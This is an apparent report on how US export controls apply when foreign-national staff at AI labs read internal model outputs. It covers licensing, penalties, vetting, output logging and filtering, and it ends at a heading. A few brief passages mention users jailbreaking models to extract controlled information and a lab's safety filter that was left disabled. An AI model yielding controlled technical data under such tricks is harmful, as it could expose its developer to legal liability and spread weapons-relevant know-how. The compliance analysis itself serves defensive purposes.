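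A foreign national employee might not need a license to receive a model's answer about advanced chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS can better minimize risk of unauthorized releases to China, report says* describes a policy, effective October 7, 2022, that excluded certain deemed exports from certain license requirements. It let US companies show Chinese nationals in the United States some technology and source code for advanced computing and chipmaking without a license. Lab staff may well ask a model about chip design. But the policy lifted only certain requirements, and a lab would have to check that it still covers the item and that the item isn't controlled for another reason.

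The second employee is an Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada and now works in San Francisco on a temporary visa. Under the EAR, the release is treated as an export to the country of his most recent citizenship or permanent residency, which is Canada, so it needs no license. If he had not become a permanent resident of Canada, the lab would have needed a license for India.

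The third employee is an Iranian citizen with a green card, so she is not a foreign person. She can read the answer in the San Francisco office without a license, even though Iran is under some of the strictest US controls. Her green card does not exempt her if she takes the transcript to Tehran on her laptop. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an export to include taking an item out of the United States "in any manner", and this applies whatever the traveler's nationality.

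The fourth is a British citizen in the lab's London office. When a model in California sends him the answer, the lab makes an ordinary export to the United Kingdom, which needs no license in this example. His nationality doesn't change the analysis because he is reading the answer in his own country.

The fifth employee is a Chinese citizen who sits next to him. The transmission to London is still an ordinary export to the United Kingdom. But when she reads the answer there, that release is also a deemed reexport to China, because she is a citizen of a different country from the one where it happens. The lab needs a license for China unless one of the exclusions for staff abroad applies.

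The results are stricter if the amplifier is a military one that the ITAR cover.

| Employee | Civilian amplifier, under the EAR | Military amplifier, under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa, San Francisco | License needed for China | Approval needed for China, with a policy of denial |
| Indian citizen with Canadian permanent residency, San Francisco | No license needed, because the release counts as an export to Canada | Approval needed for both India and Canada, unless an exemption applies |
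| Iranian citizen with a green card, San Francisco | No license needed inside the United States | No approval needed inside the United States |
| British citizen, London | No license needed for the United Kingdom | Approval needed for the United Kingdom, unless an exemption applies |
| Chinese citizen, London | License needed for China, unless an exclusion for staff abroad applies | Approval needed for the United Kingdom and for China, unless an exemption for screened employees applies |

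If all five employees read the same transcript, the lab has made a separate decision about each of them. A license for the first employee would not cover the fifth, or another Chinese employee in San Francisco.

### Staff in the London office

The Chinese citizen in London may not need a license. Section 734.20 of the EAR lets an entity outside the United States share technology with a permanent employee from a third country if the entity is authorized to receive the technology, releases it only in the United States or a country where the entity operates, and has effective procedures against diversion.

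It must also meet one of six conditions. For example, the employee might hold a security clearance from the UK government. Or the entity can have her sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen her for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It then has to keep the screening records for five years or for as long as she works there, whichever is longer, and show them to BIS on request.

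Section 734.20 doesn't cover releases by a company in the United States. A lab might therefore be able to show a Chinese citizen an answer in London without a license, even though it would need one to show her the same answer in San Francisco. This difference has no obvious security reason, since the lab can probably supervise her at least as well at its headquarters.

The screening will exclude many people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says substantive contacts include regular travel to an embargoed country, continuing contact with its nationals, a home there, or income from there. An employee who has such contacts "shall be presumed to raise a risk of diversion" unless BIS decides otherwise. Someone who visits her parents in Shanghai every year would probably fail, while someone who left China as a child and has no ties there might pass.

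The section 734.20 exclusion is also harder for AI labs to use because it covers only releases "by an entity outside the United States". If a London subsidiary shows the employee a transcript it already has, the subsidiary has released it. If she types a prompt and a server in California generates the response, Commerce could argue that the US parent released the technology and that the exclusion therefore does not apply. The rule dates from 2016, when the usual case was a foreign company with its own copy of a file. A lab that relies on the exclusion should have the London company receive and control the outputs, or check with BIS beforehand.

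The exclusion covers a contractor only if she counts as a permanent employee, which requires her to work full time and exclusively for the company, under its direction, in a long-term relationship. Someone who rates model answers a few hours a week through an online platform would not qualify.

UK law also applies to London staff, and complying with the EAR does not excuse a breach of it. The test for whether information is controlled is similar. According to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among several dozen countries, also limits technology controls to information "required" for a listed item's controlled performance and generally exempts information in the public domain. SIPRI adds that governments differ in how strictly they interpret some of the criteria, so a lab cannot assume that British officials would classify a model's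 answer as BIS would.

The main difference is that UK law mostly controls technology leaving the country, and neither the UK nor the EU has a general equivalent of the deemed export rule. Azman (2025), in *Owning the Code, Losing Control*, explains that a UK exporter needs a license to transfer listed technology abroad, or unlisted technology that it knows or suspects is for weapons of mass destruction, and that transfers by email, cloud service or remote access can count. If the Chinese citizen reads the answer at her desk in London, that would not normally be an export under UK law, but sending it to a colleague in Shanghai could be. Sending it to San Francisco could also need a UK license, even though the lab's headquarters is there.

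The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which Azman notes still applies in Northern Ireland, also covers some military uses in embargoed countries. US law applies in addition to these rules, so if the answer is subject to the EAR, the London office needs US authorization for the deemed reexport even if the UK requires nothing.

### Applying to BIS

A lab that needs a license for an employee applies to BIS online. Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), each application can cover only one foreign person, and BIS sends back any application that lists more than one. A lab with 40 Chinese citizens who need to read the same test results would have to file 40 applications.

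Each application includes the employee's passport, visa and work authorization, a letter of explanation, a résumé, and the lab's technology control plan. BIS uses the résumé to judge whether the employee might divert the technology, so it asks for much more detail than an employer normally would. The lab has to list the employee's place of birth, any other citizenships and permanent residencies, degrees, jobs and publications. It also has to describe any military service, including rank, and explain any gaps in employment or education.

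The letter will probably be harder for an AI lab to write than for a chip company. It must identify the technology by ECCN and describe its limits, how the employee will receive it, and what she will do with it. BIS warns that "for research purposes" is too vague. A chip company can meet these requirements by listing the drawings the employee will work from, but an AI lab has to predict what a model will write.

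If an evaluator plans to ask 200 questions about microwave amplifiers, an engineer can read them and reasonably predict which technology entries a good answer would fall under. Nobody can do this for an employee who uses the assistant for whatever comes up. A license is therefore practical for a defined project but poorly suited to general access. If the application listed every technology entry, BIS would learn very little about what the employee would receive.

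BIS's policy is to approve an application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the lab accepts the license conditions. The standard conditions require the employee to certify in writing that she understands the license, and the lab to report each year on her immigration and employment status. The license is valid only while her visa and work authorization are valid. If she gets a green card, she no longer needs the license.

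The odds of approval look fairly good, though none of the available figures is specific to deemed exports. BIS's *FY 2023 Annual Report* records 37,943 applications of all kinds, of which BIS approved 85 percent, returned 13 percent without action and denied 2 percent. The approval rate for China was probably lower. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) counted 24,048 applications for exports to China in fiscal years 2018 to 2022, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg give 17,801 approvals over the same period, or about 74 percent. BIS has become stricter since then. In its latest report, it takes credit for "ending the Biden Administration's practice of rubber-stamping export license applications", so the older rates are not a reliable guide to a lab's chances now.

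### How long a license takes

BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 says the bureau processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, in an average of 62 days. The average was 60 days in 2024 and 38 days in fiscal year 2023. BIS points out that 62 days is well within the 90-day statutory benchmark and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work in late 2025.

Review by other agencies causes part of the delay. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of technology exporters by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that BIS may refer an application to other departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the application goes to one interagency committee and, if necessary, to another. The clock stops in only a few situations, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

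Exporters describe much longer waits. In August 2026, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reported that some of its members' applications had been pending for one to two years. More than half of the companies said comparable licenses had taken one to three months under earlier administrations. A July letter to BIS on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) cites reports that the agency was holding routine applications indefinitely, and notes that Commerce had lost about 20 percent of its staff.

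These complaints and the 62-day average could all be accurate. The average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so an application pending for 18 months does not raise it until BIS decides it. The Business Council's members also have an interest in faster licenses for sales to China, and CSIS cautions that its sample leans toward semiconductor exports, which are among the most sensitive. An application for a Canadian-trained chemist to read one set of test results might be much quicker.

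Even at the official average processing time, a lab that wants a Chinese citizen to help with an evaluation in March would have to apply around the start of January, when the model she will test may still be in training. The lab would do better to apply for people in sensitive roles as soon as it hires them, and to describe the subjects they will work on rather than a particular model.

### When an answer falls under the ITAR

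Under the EAR, reviewers assess each applicant's individual risk, so a Chinese citizen with a suitable background has some chance of getting a license. Under the ITAR, her application would almost certainly fail regardless of her background because of the policy of denial.

A lab often can't tell in advance which set of regulations a model's answer will fall under. Suppose it has an EAR license for a Chinese citizen to test a model on civilian amplifiers. She asks how to keep an amplifier cool at high power, and the model answers with a non-public method specific to a military aircraft's radar. She reads the answer before anyone has classified it. The EAR license does not cover this method, and the lab could not have obtained ITAR approval for her to see it.

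Companies usually settle such doubts by asking DDTC to rule on whether an item is under the ITAR. That works for a product that already exists, but not for an answer the model has yet to write. The lab also cannot solve the problem by treating every doubtful answer as an EAR item, because a BIS license does not authorize the release of technical data that the State Department controls.

No one knows how often this would happen. The Law Reform Institute's testers asked about defense articles directly, so an employee who asks only about civilian products should receive technical data much less often than they did. Just Security concludes that labs may need to keep Chinese nationals out of work designed to elicit weapons information, such as some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations, but would probably not have to bar them from models altogether. This seems right, because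 the chance of an accidental ITAR release is concentrated in a few kinds of test, and banning all access would stop a great deal of harmless work to remove a small remaining risk.

### Who caused the release?

If the lab has no license and a foreign employee reads a controlled answer from the model, several parties may have contributed to the disclosure. The lab built the model and gave her an account, a manager may have assigned the test, and she wrote the prompt.

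The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel apply this definition to a member of the public in China who gets controlled information from an American chatbot. They argue that the user can't be the exporter because he is the recipient. The best candidate, they say, is the company that developed the model and gave him access, because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards it has.

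The argument is at least as strong for a lab's own employee. The lab knows who she is, pays her to use the model and can read her conversations with it. BIS's application form supports this view, since it lists the lab as the applicant and the employee as the "ultimate consignee", or final recipient. The definition of exporter supports it less clearly, because it refers to sending items out of the country and a deemed export happens inside the country.

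But the employee may also be responsible. Section 734.15(b) requires authorization for "any act" that causes a release, "through use of 'access information' or otherwise, to yourself or another person".

Read literally, this includes writing a prompt. The words "or otherwise" mean the act need not involve a password, and "to yourself" means the same person can both cause the release and receive it. A Chinese citizen who asks a model for a controlled production method, and gets it, has caused a release to herself. If an American colleague asks the question and pastes the answer into a chat channel that she reads, he has caused a release "to another person". An engineer who sets up an automated test that emails every transcript to a team that includes foreign nationals has also caused a release if one of them reads a transcript containing controlled technology.

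The provision could reasonably be read more narrowly. BIS (2016) adopted it in a rule that also defined "access information", and it is obviously aimed at people who use a password or key to open an existing file. They usually have some idea what the file contains. An employee who asks a model how to cool an amplifier may have no idea that the answer will be controlled, and it would be harsh to treat her as an unlicensed exporter because the output included more than she asked for.

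The wording does little to help her, though, because section 734.15(b) does not require knowledge, unlike the rule on giving someone else a password. BIS evidently knew how to include such a requirement and left it out here. The better view is that both the lab and the employee can be responsible, but that BIS would have much more reason to pursue the lab if the violation was innocent. Only the lab could have classified the subject, applied for a license or kept her off the test, and a license issued to the lab would have made her prompt lawful.

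In recent cases, BIS has also charged parties other than the direct exporter. In January 2025, the machine tool maker Haas Automation settled with BIS, mostly over charges that it had "caused, aided or abetted" shipments of parts to blacklisted parties in Russia and China. BIS could use the same kind of charge against a manager who told a foreign employee to run a test that needed a license.

### Civil and criminal penalties

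Civil liability under the export rules is strict, so the government doesn't have to show that anyone intended to break the law or was careless. Khawam and Schnabel write that a company is not automatically excused even if a user tricked its model with a jailbreak. A lab could therefore owe a civil penalty for an answer it had told its staff not to seek and trained the model not to give. Its precautions would still matter, because an agency can decide whether to bring a case and how large a penalty to demand.

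Criminal liability requires willfulness, which broadly means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. An evaluator who asks the questions on her list and is surprised by an answer has not acted willfully. A manager who has read in a legal memo that the test needs a license, and runs it anyway to meet a release date, is in a much worse position. So is an employee who collects missile data from an internal model to send to a foreign government.

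Upadhyay gave the maximum penalties as of April 2026:

| Penalty | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Civil, per violation | About $374,000, or more for a high-value transaction | Over $1.2 million |
| Criminal fine, per violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Prison, for willful violations | Up to 20 years | Up to 20 years |

A company can also lose its export privileges. That could be worse than a fine for a lab with overseas offices and customers.

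If the government treats each controlled answer as a violation, fifty answers would carry a maximum civil penalty of about $18.7 million under the EAR and over $60 million under the ITAR. Nobody knows whether an agency would count this way, since one conversation might produce ten answers about the same component. But BIS often charges many violations in a single case, such as 74 against the chipmaker GlobalFoundries for one set of shipments.

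BIS reports that civil and criminal penalties also grew, from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, $252 million for exports to a blacklisted company. BIS describes the fine as the statutory maximum.

The value of the goods is a poor guide to the size of a fine. GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 over wafers worth about $17 million, while Haas agreed to pay $1.5 million over machine parts worth about $29,000. A model's answer has no obvious price, and BIS's guidelines let applicants list the value of technology as a nominal $1, but a low listed value would not protect a lab from a large penalty.

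### Disclosing a violation

A lab that finds a controlled answer in its logs has to decide whether to tell the government. Voluntary disclosure generally counts in a company's favor. In 2023, BIS clarified that it would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant possible violation as an aggravating factor, which can increase the penalty, according to its report for that year.

The word "significant" leaves room for judgment. If a lab finds that an Indian engineer accidentally received one answer about an amplifier slightly over the power limit, it might reasonably fix the cause and keep a record. If it finds a hundred transcripts in which a Chinese citizen received unpublished methods for producing a listed toxin, it clearly should disclose them. In cases between these, the lab may have to pay an expert to classify old transcripts before it knows whether it has anything to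 disclose.

Violations don't always lead to fines, whether they are disclosed to BIS or BIS finds them itself. In fiscal year 2025, BIS issued 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative enforcement actions. Those numbers cover every kind of export, so they are weak evidence of how BIS would treat a first disclosure about a model's answers.

### Past cases

The closest large precedent is Boeing's agreement to pay $51 million over unauthorized transfers of defense technical data to foreign persons and related export violations, including some involving ITAR-controlled information. Upadhyay cites the case as a warning to technology employers. It shows that the government will penalize a major American company for letting the wrong people receive information. But the sum covers several kinds of violation, so it doesn't indicate the penalty for showing one file to one employee. Boeing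 is also a defense contractor that routinely handles technical data, so it would have had more trouble than an AI lab claiming that it didn't expect the rules to apply.

The closest recent case under the EAR involved Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to a civil penalty of about $95 million for supplying hardware, software and chip design technology to a Chinese military university that was using an alias. BIS charged 61 violations, most of them as knowing. The case involved technology as well as goods, but the recipient was a blacklisted customer in China, not a Cadence employee.

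Most of the other cases in the same BIS report involve physical items, such as guns sent to Mexico and aircraft flown to Russia. Customs officers can find a crate of machine parts at a port, but an employee's conversation with an internal model leaves hardly any trace outside the lab. The government is unlikely to find out about it unless the lab discloses it or a colleague reports it. The predominance of physical items in the report therefore does not mean that releases to employees are rare or that BIS tolerates them.

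## How can a lab manage access without excluding foreign staff?

An employee's conversation with an internal model leaves few traces outside the lab, so preventing and finding violations falls mostly to the lab. In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel recommend that AI labs adopt technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. They note that research universities, national laboratories and defense contractors already use such plans.

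BIS requires a technology control plan with every deemed export license application. It wants the plan to explain how the lab will keep technology licensed for one employee away from foreign colleagues who aren't authorized to see it. A lab that needs no license can write a plan too. A plan doesn't authorize access, so a Chinese citizen who needs a license to read a production method still needs one. But a plan can make such cases rare and limit the spread of technology in those that remain.

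### What goes into a plan

BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, list six elements that the agency looks for: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and awareness, and self-evaluation. BIS wrote the FAQs with laboratories and production floors in mind, so an AI lab has to adapt these elements to its own work.

BIS's *Export Compliance Guidelines* say that "export compliance flows from the top down" and include a section on a written statement of management commitment. At an AI lab, the statement probably matters less than whether the compliance officer can delay a test. If a chemical weapons evaluation has to finish by Friday and the only available chemist is still waiting for her license, an officer who can only give advice will often fail to persuade the team to wait.

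Physical security includes controlling who can see a screen, since an evaluator can open a transcript on her laptop in the office kitchen. The plan might therefore limit sensitive transcripts to certain rooms and devices. It should also block them from being opened abroad, because an evaluator who reads one on a trip to Toronto may have made an ordinary export to Canada. BIS asks license applicants for the exact address where the release will take place, which will be hard to provide if the lab lets people work anywhere.

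Staff need training on what to do when a model's answer goes beyond the question. An engineer who asks about civilian amplifiers and gets a method for military radar should know to stop, leave the answer where it is and call the compliance team. Her instinct may be to paste it into a chat channel and ask whether it looks sensitive, but that could release it to everyone in the channel. Managers also need training so they don't keep green-card holders off work the rules let them do.

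Self-evaluation means checking that the controls work. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractor platforms for about a year because of one wrong setting. A lab could catch that kind of mistake by regularly testing every route that staff and contractors use with a harmless question that the filter should flag. It should also check access lists when people change jobs or immigration status.

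Stony Brook University's *Technology Control Plans* describes plans that the university tailors to each research project. This approach would also suit a lab, which could have a short plan for the whole company and a separate one for each weapons-related evaluation. Each evaluation's plan would cover the subjects of the questions, who may read the answers and where the transcripts will be stored.

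### Logging prompts and outputs

The information security element changes most. Just Security explains that access logs in other industries track who opened which stored files. A model can generate controlled information on demand, so the article recommends that labs log the model's inputs and outputs instead.

An investigator may need both the prompts and the model's replies to tell whether a foreign employee received anything controlled. Suppose a log shows only that an engineer from India used an internal model for twelve minutes. The investigator can't tell from this what she received. Her prompts alone wouldn't settle it, since a question about a civilian product can produce an answer about a military one. The replies alone may not be enough either, because a reply such as "reduce the gap to 40 microns and repeat" can't be interpreted without seeing what she had asked.

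The log also needs to record which version of the model she used and which safeguards were on. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that outside customers reach a model through defined interfaces with limited permissions, while some internal users can change its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's question) or adjust its behavioral guidelines. Two employees who type the same question may therefore get very different answers.

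AI agents make access harder to track. A coding agent may search the lab's files, run programs and save a report before its user reads any of the output. A log that covers only the chat window won't include the report, which a colleague may open before the user does. The lab should record what the agent read and where it put the results.

A lab that avoids keeping detailed logs for fear of documenting its own violations gains little protection, because civil liability doesn't depend on whether it knew about a release. Without logs, the lab also can't work out what happened when an employee reports a suspicious answer, or make a complete voluntary disclosure.

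### Vetting people according to their access

Personnel screening should depend on the harm someone could do with their access. Just Security proposes three levels. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared against government lists of restricted parties. Those who query unreleased models, or who run cyber tests or tests involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw model weights or disable safeguards would face the most rigorous checks.

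The middle level is too broad. Labs use unreleased models widely for ordinary work, so "those who query unreleased models" could include most of a lab's staff. It would make more sense to put people who use a filtered internal assistant for coding at the first level, and reserve the middle level for people who use versions with reduced safeguards or run sensitive tests.

| What the employee can do | Vetting | Other controls |
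|---|---|---|
| Use a filtered model for ordinary work | Immigration status and restricted-party lists | Logging and an output filter |
| Use a model with reduced safeguards, or run weapons-related or cyber tests | Review of foreign contacts as well | License check before the test, then expert review of transcripts |
| Move weights or disable safeguards | Detailed questionnaire and continuing checks as well | Approval by two people for each action |

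Even the basic list check can affect whether someone needs a license. BIS's FAQs give the example of an Indian citizen on sabbatical from an organization on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that face special license requirements. Because he still works there, a company needs a license to share technology with him even if it could share the same technology with other Indian citizens without one. If he had left the organization, the company would need a license only for technology that requires one for India. A lab that hosts visiting researchers should therefore ask whether they still have a job at home.

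For the second level, Just Security borrows a test from the ITAR, found in eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*. This section lets certain foreign companies share technical data with employees of other nationalities after screening them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. It states that nationality alone does not prohibit access. The EAR allow similar screening for staff abroad.

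That principle has a narrow legal effect. Section 126.18 applies only to foreign organizations already authorized to receive the data, and only to transfers abroad. A lab in San Francisco can use the same questions in its own vetting, but a Chinese citizen who passes would still need DDTC's approval to see technical data there.

A lab that voluntarily copies the questions from section 126.18 can judge the answers more sensibly. Under that section, contact with nationals of certain countries creates a presumption of risk, so weekly calls to a mother in Shanghai could count against an employee much as paid consulting for a Chinese defense company would. The lab isn't bound by that presumption when it decides who may join a sensitive team.

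The US government's security clearance rules distinguish foreign ties that raise a security concern from those that don't. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), often called SEAD-4, set out 13 subjects to consider, including foreign influence, finances and the handling of protected information. Under the foreign influence guideline, contact with a relative abroad raises a concern if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation. The reviewer then considers the country, the relative's position and whether the person is likely to have to choose between the relative's interests and those of the United States. For example, an employee's calls to their mother in Shanghai would probably matter less if she were a retired teacher than if she worked for a military research institute.

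SEAD-4 binds federal agencies, and a lab should not adopt all of it. Its first guideline concerns allegiance to the United States, which is an odd requirement for employees the lab hired knowing they were foreign citizens. It also requires agencies to resolve any doubt in favor of national security, and a lab that did the same could exclude many people it has no good reason to distrust. The questions about outside pressure, conflicts of interest and debt are more useful. The government also provides for review when it denies or revokes eligibility, and a lab could offer a similar appeal.

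Whether an employee is a security risk is separate from whether the lab needs a license to give that employee access. The lab may need a license for an employee with no worrying contacts because of her citizenship, but it doesn't need one for a US citizen with large debts and a foreign business partner. It should still vet him as carefully as anyone else who can copy the weights.

### Controls on the most sensitive access

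Thorough vetting can still miss someone who poses a risk, so the people with the most access need other limits too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable governments. It assigns staff to five sensitivity levels based on their access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Baseline checks are enough at the lowest level, while the top two require interviews with employees and their references.

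Two people, at least one of them with the highest clearance, must approve any operation on the weights. Two authorized people must also be present at all times in the areas that hold protected systems. Under these rules, one dishonest employee can't move the weights alone, so the lab doesn't have to be right about everyone it vetted.

The draft also limits how much data can leave the area that holds the weights, and bans interactive coding inside that area. Elsewhere on the secure network, researchers can run experimental code that hasn't had full human review. A plan for export-controlled outputs could follow the same pattern, with strict rules for a few projects and much lighter ones for the rest.

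The standard is designed to prevent theft, so a lab could meet it in full and still show an unlicensed colleague an answer containing controlled technology. It would also be excessive for most deemed export problems. For example, the draft requires radio-shielded walls, which a lab doesn't need to keep an unlicensed chemist from reading a transcript.

### Help from the government

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against the adversaries they consider, and leave open whether labs will need government help. A lab can check a résumé and call references, but it can't see what intelligence agencies know about a candidate's contacts.

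The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the June letter to Anthropic, could lead to government help with vetting staff. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, joint testing and help with personnel vetting. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive counterintelligence information to itself and give the lab only a recommendation about access. This arrangement could also avoid some state-law limits on background checks.

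The 120 days ended in early October 2026, and no agency appears to have announced vetting help for a particular lab. Agencies may still be providing it privately. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of a new government process for advanced AI remained confidential. But the memorandum doesn't guarantee vetting to anyone and expressly creates no enforceable rights, so a lab can't rely on getting help.

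A favorable recommendation wouldn't replace a license either, because the memorandum doesn't change the EAR or the ITAR. A lab would still have to apply to BIS even if an intelligence agency had just cleared the employee. The agencies could reasonably coordinate so that one investigation served both purposes, but the memorandum doesn't direct them to.

### Can experts review the outputs?

Vetting can reduce the risk that an employee will misuse an answer, but somebody still has to classify the answer to find out whether it was export-controlled. That would be hard to do across a whole lab.

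Suppose 1,000 foreign staff each receive 100 outputs a day, and one output in 100,000 is controlled. A filter catches every controlled output but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. An expert spends two hours classifying each flagged output. The figures are invented, though two hours fits Khawam and Schnabel's estimate that a classification typically takes hours.

outputs per day = 1,000 × 100 = 100,000

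controlled outputs = 100,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1

false alarms = 99,999 × 1% ≈ 1,000

review time = 1,001 × 2 hours ≈ 2,000 hours

The lab would need about 250 experts, each working an eight-hour day, to find one controlled answer. It is very unlikely to hire that many, and most of them would spend months without finding anything.

False alarms cause nearly all the work. If controlled outputs were ten times as common, the experts would find ten a day, and the total would rise only to about 2,020 hours. To get one false alarm for each real case, the filter would have to wrongly flag only one in 100,000 harmless outputs, a thousandth of its current error rate.

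An automated filter that blocks only the answers a particular employee needs a license to receive is unlikely soon. Khawam and Schnabel argue that current automated systems can't reliably combine the technical details of an answer with its regulatory classification, the recipient's nationality and whether the information is already public. Employers, unlike the operator of a public chatbot, can find out who is asking. Once a filter had ruled out the ITAR, it could let a Canadian employee see a civilian answer that needs no license for Canadians. But it would still have to recognize whether a production method is new or already published.

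Reviewing a sample of the flags takes less time. Thiergart and colleagues, who address the different task of screening data that enters a secure network, let organizations review either every flag or a sample large enough to check how well the detector works. If the lab reviewed 50 random flags a day, it would need about 100 hours and find a controlled answer roughly once every 20 working days. It would learn a good deal about the filter's mistakes but miss most of the violations.

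Limiting the review to sensitive roles could work much better. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 employees run weapons-related tests and receive 80% of the controlled outputs.

| Each working day | All 1,000 foreign staff | 50 in sensitive roles |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Controlled outputs | 1 | 0.8 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 50 |
| Expert hours | About 2,000 | About 100 |
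| Full-time experts | About 250 | About 13 |

The lab would save 95% of the work and miss one controlled output every five days. Thirteen experts is still a large team, but the lab could reduce it by reviewing only tests on subjects the control lists cover, or by having an engineer quickly discard the obvious mistakes.

The saving depends on the 80% assumption. If controlled answers were spread evenly among the staff, the 50 evaluators would receive only 5% of them, and the lab would miss nearly all the rest. Anthropic's search of its contractor conversations suggests that sensitive answers are concentrated among testers, but the search covered only biological harm, and answers about radar or engines might be spread differently.

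For the other 950 employees, the filter could withhold flagged answers without expert review. With a 1% error rate, each employee would lose about one harmless answer a day, and could request a review if she needed it. If staff requested reviews of one withheld answer in ten, the experts would have about 100 to read a day, which would take 200 hours. That is a lot of work for mostly harmless answers, but the lab could reduce it by telling staff to try rephrasing the question first.

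Using a filter to withhold an answer prevents the release, whereas an expert who reviews the log afterward can't undo it. Filtering won't work for evaluators, because it would hide the answers they are trying to get. For them, the lab has to decide which subjects the test will cover and obtain any licenses beforehand, or assign the test to people who don't need a license.

### Logs that contain controlled information

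If model outputs can be subject to export controls, a log of every output may become the company's largest collection of controlled information. A foreign security engineer who opens the log to investigate a software fault could receive more controlled information in an hour than the evaluators received in a week.

The lab should restrict the sensitive parts of the log to people who need no license or already have the right one. Encryption helps if the lab controls who has the key, since giving someone the key can itself require authorization.

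If the lab used the logs to train its next model, that model might learn a controlled method and reproduce it for other employees, or for the public after release. The plan should exclude sensitive transcripts from training data unless someone has cleared them.

Deleting the logs quickly would reduce these risks but make it harder to investigate a violation discovered months later. One compromise is to delete routine coding conversations after a fixed period and keep flagged ones longer in a more restricted system. The lab would have to check its record-keeping duties first, and it shouldn't delete anything that might be evidence of a violation.

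### Colleagues and shared documents

A lab that monitors only its foreign employees' chats will miss model answers they get from colleagues. If an American evaluator pastes a controlled production method into the team's shared notes and a colleague from India reads it there, the reader's own chat logs will contain no trace of it.

BIS's FAQs say there is "no more effective way" to disclose sensitive know-how than to work side by side. Modern offices add many other ways to disclose it, including screen sharing, automatic meeting notes and emails that quote a document's latest changes.

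The easiest solution is to restrict access to test transcripts from the start. A lab could save the results of weapons-related tests to a restricted workspace, and evaluators could share a short summary after someone has checked it. A summary such as "The model completed four of the nine steps" will usually be safe to circulate, but a description of the steps may not be. The same restrictions have to apply to any internal assistant that searches company documents.

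Labels help too, though staff will forget to use them. Restricting every transcript from a particular test by default is more reliable than asking evaluators to judge each one.

### Would this slow research down?

Some access controls would slow research. Evaluators would have to wait for licenses, and researchers who now read one another's transcripts freely would lose some of that access. The research organization RAND warns that overly stringent government security requirements for AI could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. A lab's own rules can have similar effects, and even a few classification experts would be expensive for a small lab.

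But the burden depends heavily on how many people the strict rules cover. In the example above, 950 of the 1,000 foreign staff keep using internal models and lose about one answer a day. An engineer who has to rephrase a question will barely notice. Stopping a coding agent in the middle of an overnight job would be more annoying, so the lab might withhold the flagged answer but let the agent continue with other tasks.

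The 50 evaluators face most of the delay, though applying for licenses early would shorten it. Without a plan, a lab with nervous lawyers would probably keep every foreign employee off the newest models, which would slow research far more.

### What labs have disclosed

The public knows little about how labs manage foreign employees' access to internal models. Anthropic's disclosures about monitoring its staff's use of these models don't cover whether it classifies their outputs under export law. Any lab that has applied for a deemed export license in recent years should have given BIS a technology control plan, but it doesn't have to publish the plan.

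Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI appear in the acknowledgments of the SL5 draft. This shows that the companies are interested in graduated vetting, but not that they have adopted it, and the draft says that the people named don't necessarily endorse its contents. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most frontier labs are somewhere between finishing level 2 and reaching level 3 on the five-level security scale. This is only an informed guess, since the speaker adds that it is "not publicly stated anywhere".

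New laws may lead developers to disclose more. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) explains that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on their safeguards. These reports could describe access limits and monitoring, but they cover AI risks in general, so a developer could probably write one without mentioning deemed exports.

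*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that labs disclose more specific details, including roughly how many employees can use internal models, how senior they are, which access tiers apply and whether the lab logs their interactions. A lab could publish this without revealing controlled information or identifying its foreign staff. Outsiders would also need to know how many people can use versions with reduced safeguards, because that number largely determines how much expert review the lab would need.

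## What do employment, privacy and immigration law allow a lab to do?

To follow a technology control plan, a lab has to ask staff about their citizenship and sometimes bar them from certain work based on the answer. In most other settings, an employer would risk a lawsuit by doing this. Orrick's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination When Complying with US Export Control Laws* (2023), a law firm's note, describes the conflict between immigration law, which forbids employers to base hiring on citizenship, immigration status or national origin, and export law, which restricts what they can share with foreign persons.

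Immigration law and export controls conflict less than they seem to, because almost all the people whom immigration law protects most strongly need no export license.

### Who is protected

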